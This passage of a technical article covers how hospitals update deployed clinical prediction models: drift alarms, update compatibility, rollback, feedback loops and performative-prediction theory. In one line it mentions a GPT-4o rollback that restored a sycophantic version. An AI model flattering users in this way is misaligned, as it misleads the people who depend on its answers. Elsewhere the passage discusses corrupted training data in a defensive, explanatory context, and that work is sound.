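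The difference between iterations 7 and 8 is tiny. If sepsis is as common in the reference set as in the first training set, the reference set has about 360 cases, so half a point is about two patients. When the team repeatedly resampled the reference set, iteration 7 went to review in only 59% of the resamples. A rule based on confidence intervals, which the article recommends for smaller samples, would handle such borderline results better than a fixed cutoff.

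AEGIS approved iteration 9 without conditions because its sensitivity was high, even though its false-alarm rate was 14.4%, more than twice the first version's 6.7%. Nurses on a ward would notice that increase immediately. The approval rule compared only sensitivity with the first version's, and specificity just had to stay above 60%.

The AUC hardly changed throughout. Even the rejected iteration 10 had an AUC of 0.912, against 0.922 for the first version, so it still ranked patients well. Its decision threshold was probably wrong, because the software chose it from training data with false labels. An acceptance rule based on AUC alone would have released a model that missed more than half of the patients with sepsis.

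Afdideh and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds. The model used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so it could not have given an early warning in practice.

### What a drift alarm can detect

AEGIS measures drift one input at a time. For each of 34 inputs, it compares the distribution in a new batch with an older one using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

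D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

where F(x) is the share of patients with a value of at most x. With 34 tests, some would look significant by chance, so AEGIS applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, each input would need a p-value below about 0.0015. The drift score is the share of inputs that pass.

The team also tested this score on the naturally occurring difference between the two hospitals. They drew 100 batches from each and checked how well the score separated the two sets. In the table below, the AUC is the chance that a batch from the second hospital scores higher than one from the first.

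| Patients per batch | AUC | Average score, second hospital | Batches above the 0.30 threshold, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

The score separated the hospitals perfectly in batches of 100 or more patients, but the warning threshold of 0.30 caught none of the 100-patient batches and worked reliably only from about 500 patients. No batch from the first hospital crossed the threshold, which is encouraging, but the batches all came from a single pool of patients, so they provide little evidence about false alarms in later years.

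The average score also rises steadily with batch size, even though the difference between the hospitals stays the same, because a larger batch lets the test detect smaller differences. A hospital that uses the score should set the threshold for one batch size and keep to that size. It should also check how large each difference is, because even a trivial one becomes statistically significant in a very large batch.

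The alarm never went off at its 0.90 threshold in this test, even when every patient came from another hospital. At that threshold, it therefore detects only extreme faults, such as a broken data feed.

The score measures covariate shift alone and can stay at zero during concept drift. AEGIS can detect concept drift only indirectly, when the released version does worse on new patients whose outcomes are known. The test also misses changes in how inputs occur together. For example, high pulse and low blood pressure could start to appear in the same patients more often without changing either input's own distribution.

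### Updates that break operators' expectations

An update can pass every test of the model and still make the ward less safe. Nurses learn which kinds of patients the alert tends to be wrong about and check those patients themselves. A new version with fewer errors may make them on kinds of patients that nurses have stopped checking.

Suppose the old version of the alert is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, and all 100 of them have just had surgery. Nurses know this weakness and correct 80 of the errors, so the final decision is right for 980 patients. The new version is wrong about only 70 patients, of whom 30 have just had surgery and 40 are geriatric patients. The old version was always right about geriatric patients. Nurses correct 24 of the 30 surgical errors but none of the 40 errors about geriatric patients. The alert's accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but the accuracy of the final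 decisions falls from 98% to 95.4%.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea of compatibility between an update and users' earlier experience. A simple measure is

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, if the 30 surgical errors are ones that the old version also made, compatibility is 860/900, or about 96%. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training did not produce compatible updates. They proposed to train the new version with an extra penalty for errors that the old version didn't make. In outline, the training minimises

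average loss + λ × average loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the update more compatible but often somewhat less accurate. Developers can choose the balance, and the researchers found updates that were more compatible and still accurate.

Users don't all have the same experience. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users and reports a better trade-off on average, but in one test, where groups of records stood in for users, the same training method improved the trade-off by 72% for one group and worsened it by 21% for another. A hospital would struggle to personalize an alert that thirty nurses on a ward share.

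The penalty also treats all new errors alike, although the errors nurses would not catch matter most. To find these, the engineers can list the patients whom the old version assessed correctly and the candidate gets wrong, then ask a few experienced nurses which of those errors they would have noticed. If many errors fall in a group of patients for whom nurses trust the alert, the engineers can reject the candidate or warn the nurses before releasing it.

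Compatibility is another reason to update slowly. Nurses can learn a version's weaknesses over several months, but a system like Composer changes every five hours, which is too often for anyone to learn its weaknesses. Its users may do better to check all of its work with equal care.

### Watching the released version

The hospital needs measurements of the released version as well as nurses' experience of it, and the most important measurements arrive late. The engineers can see within minutes that an input is missing or that scores are slow to appear. These checks are worth having because Kopanitsa found that loss of calibration was closely associated with missing and late data. Within a day, the engineers can see that the number of warnings per shift has doubled or that nurses have started to dismiss most of them. Reliable figures for missed patients take at least four days.

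Some outcomes take far longer to observe. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the makers of a blood test for cancer check its results against diagnoses made over the following 30 months. A developer who would otherwise have to wait that long to judge each version needs faster substitute measures, and has to check from time to time that they still agree with the diagnoses.

An alarm threshold balances false alarms against delay. Suppose the ward alert normally misses 10 of the 100 patients who deteriorate each month. An alarm set at 18 misses will go off by chance in about 1% of months. But if the true miss rate rises to 15%, the alarm will go off in only about 24% of months, so detecting the rise will take about four months on average. A three-month total, with an alarm at 43 misses among 300 patients, has a similar false-alarm rate and catches the same rise about two-thirds of the time.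 Using both makes sense because the monthly count catches a sudden failure sooner. Warnings that prevent transfers to intensive care also change these counts, so the more the alert affects care, the harder it is to monitor.

Afdideh and colleagues suggest a further check but have not yet tested it. The hospital would keep earlier validated versions running in the background and compare their predictions with those of the released version. A sudden rise in disagreement, particularly about one group of patients, could reveal malicious or corrupted training data that left the overall accuracy unchanged. It could also reflect a real improvement, so the hospital should investigate before withdrawing the released version.

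### Why incident reports miss gradual decline

Hospitals and manufacturers already report serious incidents with medical devices, but these reports are a poor way to detect a decline in performance. Suppose the ward alert's sensitivity falls from 90% to 84%. In a month with 100 deteriorating patients, it misses 16 instead of 10. Each missed patient looks like those it missed before, and nobody can say which six the original version would have caught. There may be no single event to report, even though the alert is clearly worse.

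Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023. They judged the reporting system insufficient for properly assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. According to Afdideh and colleagues, Babic and colleagues analyzed 943 events linked to 823 devices and pointed out that concept drift and covariate shift can't be reported because they don't count as adverse events.

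Low numbers of reports are weak evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, which is lower than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, but a database of individual incidents would also look like this if some of the devices were slowly getting worse.

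Regular measurement fills this gap. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have issued US guidance that *ClinGuard* (2026) interprets as requiring surveillance. This surveillance should measure how a system behaves in use, detect drift and bias, record safety events and lead to action. For the ward alert, it could be a monthly report of missed patients, false warnings and calibration, which the hospital compiles even when nobody has complained.

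### Stopping, restoring and relearning

The right response to an alarm depends partly on whether a good candidate is available.

| Candidate | Released version | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | No alarm | Release the candidate on the announced date |
| Fails | No alarm | Keep the released version and find out why the candidate failed |
| Passes | Alarm | Test the candidate on the cases behind the alarm before releasing it |
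| Fails | Alarm | Restore an earlier version that works on current patients, or switch the alert off |

Whenever an alarm is raised, the engineers should first freeze learning. Otherwise the next automatic update may train on the same bad data or replace the version they are investigating. If patients are at immediate risk, the hospital should restore an earlier version or switch off the alert at once, and look for the cause afterwards.

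To restore a version, engineers need its parameters, its threshold, the code that prepares its inputs and the exact format of the data. The Toronto kidney model failed on images in a new file format although its parameters had not changed. For a system built on an LLM, the stored version must also include the prompt, the memory and the documents the system searches, and the hospital must be sure it can still get the same outside model. *ClinGuard* links its records to version numbers and cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the stored file. Investigators can use these records to establish which version produced a particular warning.

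An older version can also be out of date, so the engineers should test it on recent patients' data before they need to restore it, perhaps every month alongside the candidate. The most recent stored version is not always the best one to restore. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, for example, returned users to a version that was also sycophantic.

If only one group of patients is at risk, the hospital can withdraw the alert for that group alone. Fosset and colleagues suggest retraining the algorithm on data collected from the group during the pause, then reintroducing it for those patients. A partial withdrawal limits the disruption, but the ward's software has to identify the group reliably, and nurses need to know which patients no longer have an alert.

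A rollback restores the earlier model but does not change the training data. In the sepsis test, every batch joined the training pool whether or not AEGIS accepted the resulting model. After AEGIS rejected iteration 10, the 25,000 corrupted records would still have made up 51% of the data for iteration 11. AEGIS's general design calls for expert review before new data enter the pool, but the software for this test omitted that step.

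The hospital should therefore quarantine suspect records, keeping them for investigation but out of training. These include the batch that caused the alarm and any feedback that nurses gave on the faulty version. If an earlier update was trained on any of these records, the engineers need to retrain from a version that was not. They can release records from quarantine once someone has checked the labels against the original notes. Deleting everything unusual would be a mistake, because a real change in patients can look much like a fault, and those records may be the most useful for training the next version.

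Nurses should hear about a rollback as soon as it happens. A rollback is also an update, and nurses who have adapted to the newer version may rely on the old one in cases where it is unreliable. The notice should state which version is in use, which patients need closer checking, and whether nurses' responses are still training the alert. It should also ask nurses to reassess patients whom the faulty version had rated as low-risk, since restoring the model doesn't correct decisions nurses have already made.

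## When the system changes the behaviour it learns from

The ward alert can itself cause drift, because nurses act on its warnings and their actions change which patients deteriorate. Drift alarms and acceptance tests are designed for drift that comes from outside the alert. Stationarity requires the distribution of patients and outcomes, Pₜ(x, y), to stay the same over time. Once nurses use the alert, that distribution also depends on which version they are using, so an update can change it even if the patients, staff and available treatments stay the same.

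### The treatment cycle

Suppose 1,000 similar patients come through the wards each month, and 300 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. The first version of the alert learned from records made before its release, so it gives each of the 1,000 patients a risk of 30%. This is above the 20% threshold, so nurses receive warnings, doctors treat the patients early, and only 100 deteriorate.

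The engineers then retrain the alert on that month's records. The pulse rates and blood pressures look the same as before, but only 10% of the patients deteriorated. The new version learns a risk of 10% and stops warning. Early treatment stops too, 300 patients deteriorate, and the next version learns a risk of 30% again.

| Month | Predicted risk | Warnings | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
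| 1 | 30% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | 0 | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 300 |

On average, 200 patients deteriorate each month, compared with 100 if the hospital had locked the first version. Each version accurately describes the previous month but mispredicts the next. The mix of inputs never changes, so an alarm that monitors only the inputs does not go off.

A real ward would show a less regular pattern. If early treatment cuts every patient's risk by two-thirds, the cycle affects only patients whose untreated risk is between 20% and 60%. Sicker patients stay above 20% even with treatment, so the alert keeps warning about them. The change plan would also block the second version as long as the reference set holds patients from before the release. A version that no longer warns about such patients would fail the sensitivity test. This protection weakens when the engineers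 add recent cases, because the alert has already changed their outcomes.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021), Liley, Emerson and colleagues analysed the problem mathematically, without patient data. They use "naive updating" to mean retraining that ignores the effect of the earlier score. They show that repeated naive updating can make the score converge to one that predicts its own effect, or oscillate stably between two values. They consider neither result desirable.

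If a higher score always leads to more treatment, and so to a lower observed risk, the score will either converge or oscillate from version to version. A higher score in one version produces a lower score in the next and a higher one in the version after that, so the scores in the odd-numbered versions and those in the even-numbered versions each move steadily in one direction. Both series must settle because a risk can't leave the range from 0 to 100%. The score converges if they settle at the same value and oscillates if they don't.

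The alert's predictions would converge if doctors adjusted their effort gradually instead of reacting to a threshold. If each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by half a point, successive predictions are 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, tending to 20%. That figure is correct only for patients who receive the treatment that a score of 20% normally prompts. The risk without treatment is 30%, so a doctor who reads 20% as the untreated risk underestimates it by a third.

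Liley and colleagues also show that a model's performance in use can get worse even when the methods for fitting it improve. For example, a more accurate model could help doctors prevent more deteriorations, which would make the next training records more misleading.

### How much performance retraining can cost

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulates the problem with the records of 130,000 patients from two US hospital systems. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in 2023, but the figures below come from the preprint. The effective intervention rate is the share of a model's correct warnings that staff follow and that prevent the outcome. In the example above, the alert warned about 300 patients who would have deteriorated, and staff prevented 200 of those deteriorations, so the rate was 67%.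 The simulation uses rates from 5% to 75%.

In one scenario, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care. The researchers divided the records into ten periods of equal length. They trained the model on one period, set its threshold for a sensitivity of 90%, and simulated its use in the next period by changing some deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model on data that included these changes and repeated the process.

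Even at a rate of 5%, a single retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. The drop in specificity means 730 false alarms instead of 560 for every 1,000 patients who survive. Performance roughly stabilised after one or two retrainings. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the treatment cycle would suggest.

These losses seem too large for such a small intervention rate. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 at a rate of 5% and 0.41 at a rate of 50%, so it fell more over the first 5 percentage points than over the next 45. This may be partly because the simulation also included neglect, in which 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff paid them less attention. If about 10% of patients die, a 5% intervention rate prevents 4.5 deaths per 1,000 patients, while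 neglect at the initial specificity causes about four. The comparison case apparently had no neglect, since Vaid and colleagues describe it as equivalent to laboratory conditions. If so, neglect caused nearly half of the changed outcomes, and successful treatment caused the rest.

A second scenario shows that one model can spoil the data for another. Preventing acute kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so a kidney alert changes the records that engineers later use to build a mortality model. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. At an intervention rate of 5%, 18 of these deaths disappeared from the records and the mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. At 50%, 185 disappeared and specificity was 0.54. The AUROC fell by much less, from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst. It seems unlikely that removing 18 deaths could by itself lower specificity by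 5 points. Vaid and colleagues report large fluctuations in sensitivity and specificity between updates in the retraining scenario, so some of this fall may also be chance.

In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) found smaller effects for CHARTwatch, an alert system that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining under a range of conditions. An effective intervention rate of 10% best matched what they observed. They estimated that each retraining would lower the AUC by less than 2%, but found that the losses added up over time.

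That is much less than Vaid and colleagues' loss of almost 10% at half the intervention rate. The Toronto evidence comes from one hospital and a conference poster, but it starts from how clinicians actually responded to the alert. It also makes one interpretation of Vaid's results look too broad. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* suggests that any data from patients whose care a model influenced may be inappropriate for training further models. A hospital that knows its alert rarely changes the outcome could reasonably retrain on most of its records, at least for a few updates.

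### Wrong predictions that come true

Successful treatment leads a model to underestimate risk, but the model's own wrong predictions can have the opposite effect. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes an intensive care model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. Doctors who trust the model give the patient palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the record that the next version of the model learns from.

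The researchers simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care records, in which about 10% of patients died. They changed a patient's label from survival to death whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it. After each update, they reset the model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% on the recorded data.

A simplified calculation shows why this goes wrong. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with normal treatment. The first version wrongly predicts death for 20% of them, or 180, and all 180 die. The records now show 720 survivors and no false positives at all. To get back to a rate of 20%, the engineers lower the threshold until the model also flags 144 of the 720. In the next group of patients, the true false positive rate is therefore 324 out of 900, or 36%. If the engineers use only the newest records each time, the true rate after k versions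 is

1 − 0.8ᵏ

This reaches 49% with the third version and 89% with the tenth, although the recorded rate is 20% after every adjustment.

The full simulation mixed old and new data, but a simple model's false positive rate still kept rising over about fifty updates. As in the AEGIS sepsis test, the AUC hardly changed, so the small AUC losses at CHARTwatch are only partly reassuring. In a year-by-year test with a different type of model, a version trained on the earliest data and never updated did better than an updated one when the feedback loop was present, but worse when it was absent. Retraining on only the latest year, which can help against ordinary drift, was among the worst options.

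Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and doctors would rarely withdraw treatment because of a score alone. But a milder version could easily affect the ward alert, which counts a transfer to intensive care as deterioration. If a false warning persuades a cautious doctor to transfer a patient who would have been fine on the ward, the warning is recorded as correct in the data the alert learns from. The same alert can therefore underestimate risk for patients saved by treatment and overestimate it for patients transferred as a precaution.

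### Operators who defer to the model

A model can also influence its labels without changing any outcome. Suppose reviewers see the model's answer before they label X-rays for retraining. The model finds fractures in 30% of the images, but the true share is 20%. If the reviewers copy its answer for a random 90% of the images and judge the other 10% correctly, they record fractures in 29%. The next version learns to find 29%, the one after that 28.1%, and after twelve updates the model still finds about 23%. Each version also looks more accurate than it is when compared with the reviewers' labels. The first overestimates the share by ten percentage points but seems to overestimate it by one. If the reviewers always copy the model, the error never shrinks and the model appears to be perfect.

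In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) write that this process ends with a model that predicts its own outputs instead of the labels of interest. They mostly assumed full automation, in which every false positive becomes a label, but one experiment compared this with partial deference. One model had a false positive rate of 20%, but a random half of its errors were kept out of the records. Another had a rate of 10%, and all of its errors were recorded. Both initially corrupted about the same number of labels, but the first model deteriorated less. Raising the threshold to lower the false positive rate removes only errors close to the threshold, whereas the random corrections also removed errors the model was confident about.

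This result makes independent judgement look more valuable than a stricter threshold. However, real operators probably don't correct errors at random. If they defer most when the model predicts a very high or very low risk, the errors that survive will be its confident ones.

The 2020 simulation also varied how much clinicians trusted the model. False positives rose considerably more slowly when clinicians followed the model only part of the time. Letting trust fall as the model's errors increased helped with one type of model but not with another. With the second type, the simulated clinicians judged the model on its original training data, where its false positive rate was falling, so their trust grew while the model got worse on new patients.

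Some evidence suggests that real clinicians don't defer blindly. In Colacci and colleagues' survey of 100 CHARTwatch alerts, clinicians had already expected 36, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. The study can't show whether they would have reached the same judgements without seeing the alerts.

### Operators who lose skill

Even operators who want to check the system may become worse at doing so. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. They compared examinations that doctors carried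 out without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The difference is worrying, but the study was observational and can't establish that the doctors lost skill. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the examinations without AI, so the two groups may have differed in ways they couldn't adjust for. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. Only 19 doctors took part, all experienced, and three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over years. They may instead have paid less attention when the familiar prompts were missing. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or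 without the AI, then tested them all without it, could give a clearer answer.

The Polish study measured the doctors, not the retraining of any model. If a system learns from its operators and they lose skill, their corrections would become less reliable just when its errors most needed correcting. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) describe such a loop in radiology in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. In their hypothetical scenario, radiologists lose the ability to catch errors that the AI also misses, and their confirmations of its suggestions become the labels for its next version. They also cite older research on pilots whose flying skills declined when they relied heavily on autopilot.

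Loss of skill also makes rollback less effective. If nurses have stopped noticing early signs of deterioration, switching off the alert will not return the ward to how it worked before the release.

### Changed preferences and tactics

People also change what they want or how they act in response to a system. Behdin and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender whose repeated suggestions alter a user's preferences, but they report no data on it. Adam and colleagues' 2022 paper cites research that tried to separate the effect of recommendations from the ratings people would otherwise have given. The bias from recommendations was stronger in data from a period when a recommender had been running from the start.

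House prices are an example closer to the ward alert, because the system predicts a number that people then use. According to the same paper, a retrospective analysis of Zillow, a US property website, found that its automatic valuations amplified errors in prices. An estimate that was too high tended to push the price up, and the sale price could then make the estimate look more accurate than it was.

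Some people change their behaviour to get a better result from the system. If a bank's model treats several open lines of credit as a sign of risk, an applicant may close some before applying. This improves the score without making the applicant any more likely to repay. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated this response in *Performative Prediction* (2020), using real credit records. They assumed that applicants change some features of their applications in proportion to the weight the model puts on them, while their chance of default stays the same. The relation between the features and default therefore changes after every update. Because the researchers assumed the response rather than observing it, the simulation can't show how far actual borrowers would go.

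The other party may also be a learning system. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating explicitly. Each algorithm learned from a market that the others were changing.

### The mathematics of performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues use one framework for all these cases. A model with parameters θ produces a distribution of cases D(θ), because people act on its predictions. A case z consists of a record x and an outcome y, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on that case. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

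PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters determine both the predictions and the data, but ordinary training treats the data as fixed.

This leads to two different ideas of a good model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model θ_PS is the best model for the data it produces:

θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

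Retraining a stable model produces the same model, so the engineers will see no reason to change it, even though a different model might have a lower loss once people reacted to it.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Let x be either 1 or −1, let the model predict heads with probability ½ + θx, and let the true probability be ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is the effect of the prediction. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one, which is optimal only in the sense of having the lowest loss, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, these are 0.125 and about 0.167. When x is 1, the stable model predicts heads 62.5% of the time, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 66.7% when the true figure is 63.3%. Overstating the bias lowers the loss because it makes the coin more lopsided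 and therefore easier to predict.

Repeated retraining means finding the best model for the data that the current version produced, releasing it, and doing the same again. Whether this settles depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters change by a distance d, the distribution may move by at most εd. The measure of movement is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift cases to turn one distribution into the other.
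- The smoothness β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes. If either the parameters or a case changes by d, the gradient may change by at most βd.
- The strong convexity γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the parameters change. A loss with γ above zero has a single lowest point and no flat stretches.

Write G(θ) for the model that the engineers get by retraining on D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for any two models θ and θ′,

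‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

In the proof, changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upward by at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this ratio is below 1 and every retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining therefore converges to the same stable model wherever it starts.

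The theorem also assumes that D depends only on the current model. Releasing the same version in March and in September must produce the same distribution, so there can be no outside drift and people can't carry over habits from earlier versions.

If any of the three conditions on the loss and the data fails, retraining may not converge. This is a worst-case result, so retraining may still converge when ε is above γ/β. When it does, the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. If the model has only a weak effect on the data, the stable model's loss is therefore close to the lowest possible.

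### A forecast that doubles the work

A hypothetical program forecasts how long a task will take. Without a forecast, people take 10 minutes on average. When they see a forecast of f minutes, they take 10 + 0.5f minutes, perhaps because they use some of the time the forecast seems to allow. The engineers retrain the program on the recorded times.

The first version learned from unaided work and forecasts 10 minutes. People who see this forecast take 15 minutes, so the second version forecasts 15. People then take 17.5 minutes, and later forecasts rise to 17.5, then 18.75, and towards 20. When the forecast is 20, people take 20 minutes on average. The program is then accurate on average, but the work takes twice as long as it did before anyone saw a forecast.

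The theorem covers this example. With the loss ½(y − f)², where y is the actual time, the gradient is f − y, so β and γ are both 1. If the forecast shifts everyone's time by the same amount, ε is 0.5. Each retraining halves the remaining distance to 20.

The performatively optimal forecast is also 20, so looking for it wouldn't help. At any forecast f, the average error is 10 − 0.5f, which is zero only at 20. The loss measures only forecast error, not the time people spend. A forecast of zero would keep the task at 10 minutes, but it would be off by 10 minutes on average. If the hospital wants the work done quickly, it has to include the time taken in the objective or not show the forecast.

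Retraining diverges when people respond more strongly to the forecast. If they take 10 + 1.2f minutes when the forecast is f minutes, each retraining raises the forecast by more than the last one did, and the times grow without limit. In practice people would eventually stop following the forecast, so the formula could hold only for a while.

Retraining can also overshoot. Suppose a program forecasts travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high, so that a forecast of f minutes leads to an actual time of 50 − 1.5f minutes. A forecast of 20 would be right. But if the first forecast is 22, too many drivers stay away and the trip takes 17 minutes. After retraining on that result, the program forecasts 17, which attracts so many drivers that the trip takes 24.5.

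| Actual time after a forecast f | Successive forecasts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5f | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | They tend to 20 |
| 10 + 1.2f | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | They grow without limit |
| 50 − 1.5f | 22, 17, 24.5, 13.25 | They swing further and further from 20 |

The ward alert's cycle has a different cause. When the predicted risk drops from just above 20% to just below it, every warning disappears and the true risk rises from 10% to 30%. No finite ε can describe such a jump. No stable prediction exists either, because any prediction above 20% leads to a true risk of 10% and any prediction below 20% leads to 30%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

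The optimal prediction for the ward, under squared error, is just above 20%. This is about double the observed risk, but it ensures that the warnings continue. A hospital that required accurate predictions for treated patients would therefore reject the version of the system that protects them best.

### Results that need weaker assumptions

Most modern models don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the loss of a neural network is not generally convex in its parameters, let alone strongly convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead uses the fact that common losses are convex in the network's predictions. This approach requires a stronger assumption about how the data respond to the model, so an abrupt warning threshold remains a problem.

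Engineers can also change the parameters a little at a time. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that this can still fail when ε is at least γ/β, however small the steps are. For the task that takes 10 + 1.2f minutes, for example, smaller steps only slow the growth. But they do help with overshooting. If the engineers move the travel forecast only halfway towards each new average, it goes from 22 to 19.5, then to 20.1, and converges to 20.

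Training on older data as well can have a similar effect. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves convergence under a looser condition for a method that uses the two most recent rounds of data. The travel example shows why this might work. If the engineers retrain on an equal mix of the last two batches, the forecasts are 22, 17, 20.75, 21.7, 18.2 and 20.1, and the swings gradually die out. The forecasts still don't settle for the task that takes 10 + 1.2f minutes, because both batches push the forecast upwards.

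These results still require limits on how people respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) studies algorithms that keep updating as data arrive, and shows that those with low regret reach a weaker kind of stability with no limit on ε. An algorithm has low regret if its average loss ends up no higher than that of the best single model, chosen in hindsight and tested on the same recorded data. A random choice among all the past versions of such an algorithm is stable on average, meaning that no single model would have fitted their combined data better.

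Stability of this kind can still be bad for patients. Suppose the hospital retrains the alert each month on all its records so far, starting with one month from before the release. The average recorded risk is 30%, so the alert warns and only 10% of patients deteriorate. This lowers the average to exactly 20%, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so warnings stop. The following month's records raise it to 23%, and warnings resume. The prediction gets ever closer to 20%, which in hindsight is the best single prediction for the combined records. But warnings stop every second month, so an average of 200 patients deteriorate each month instead of 100.

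### How far the theory applies to real operators

None of these results has removed the need to know something about how people respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, states the original three conditions for repeated retraining and notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of them fails. A hospital can calculate β and γ for a simple model, but ε depends on its nurses, doctors and patients. It can't learn ε from the records of a single version, because they show D(θ) for only one value of θ.

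People also remember their past experience with a system, which conflicts with the assumption that the same model always produces the same data. Nurses who have used the alert for a year may trust it more, or have lost some of their skill, even if the model hasn't changed. Trivedi and colleagues point out that AI systems can change within days, while people and institutions often need months or years to adapt. A new version may therefore be learning from reactions to a much older one. The hospital can't conclude that ε is small just because it sees little response in the first month after an update.

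Convergence may also take too long to matter. According to the theorem, reducing a starting error of 10 minutes to half a minute takes at most about six retrainings if εβ/γ is 0.5, but it may take 30 if the ratio is 0.9. With monthly updates, 30 retrainings take two and a half years, and by then the patients and treatments will have changed for other reasons.

The theorem's basic version also assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires a sensitivity below half of γ/β and a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of variables. For an alert with dozens of inputs, that would be far more patients than any hospital has, though retraining may well settle with fewer.

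The mathematics is more useful for recognising danger than for certifying safety. It suggests particular caution where a small change in a score triggers a large change in care, where operators follow the system closely, and where they can influence the recorded outcome. The ward alert has the first and third features, and may acquire the second as nurses come to trust it.

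## Measuring and retraining when the system has shaped the data

Once nurses act on the ward alert, the hospital's records no longer show how many patients would have deteriorated without it. The hospital needs that figure to judge whether the alert still helps and to retrain it. Otherwise, the next version learns to rate patients like those the alert saved as low risk. The surest way to get the figure is to withhold the alert for a few randomly chosen patients. Other methods are cheaper or easier on patients, but they depend on assumptions the hospital can't fully check.

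### A holdout group for the ward alert

For patients in a holdout group, the program computes and stores the risk as usual but never shows a warning. Patients are assigned to the group at random, so they resemble the others on average, and a difference in outcomes too large to be due to chance must come from the alert.

Suppose a larger hospital than the one so far has 2,000 patients a month and holds out 5% of them, or 100. Without the alert, 12% of patients deteriorate, and with it 10% do. The standard error of a rate p measured on n patients is

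√(p(1 − p)/n)

The holdout group's standard error is about 3.2 percentage points after one month and 0.9 after a year, when the group has grown to 1,200. One month of data is therefore nearly useless for measuring a 2-point benefit. After a year, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit would typically run from about 0.1 to 3.9 points. The hospital would need about 22 months of data for an 80% chance of detecting that benefit.

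Each year, the holdout leads to about 24 additional deteriorations among its 1,200 patients (2%), while the alert prevents about 456 among the other 22,800.

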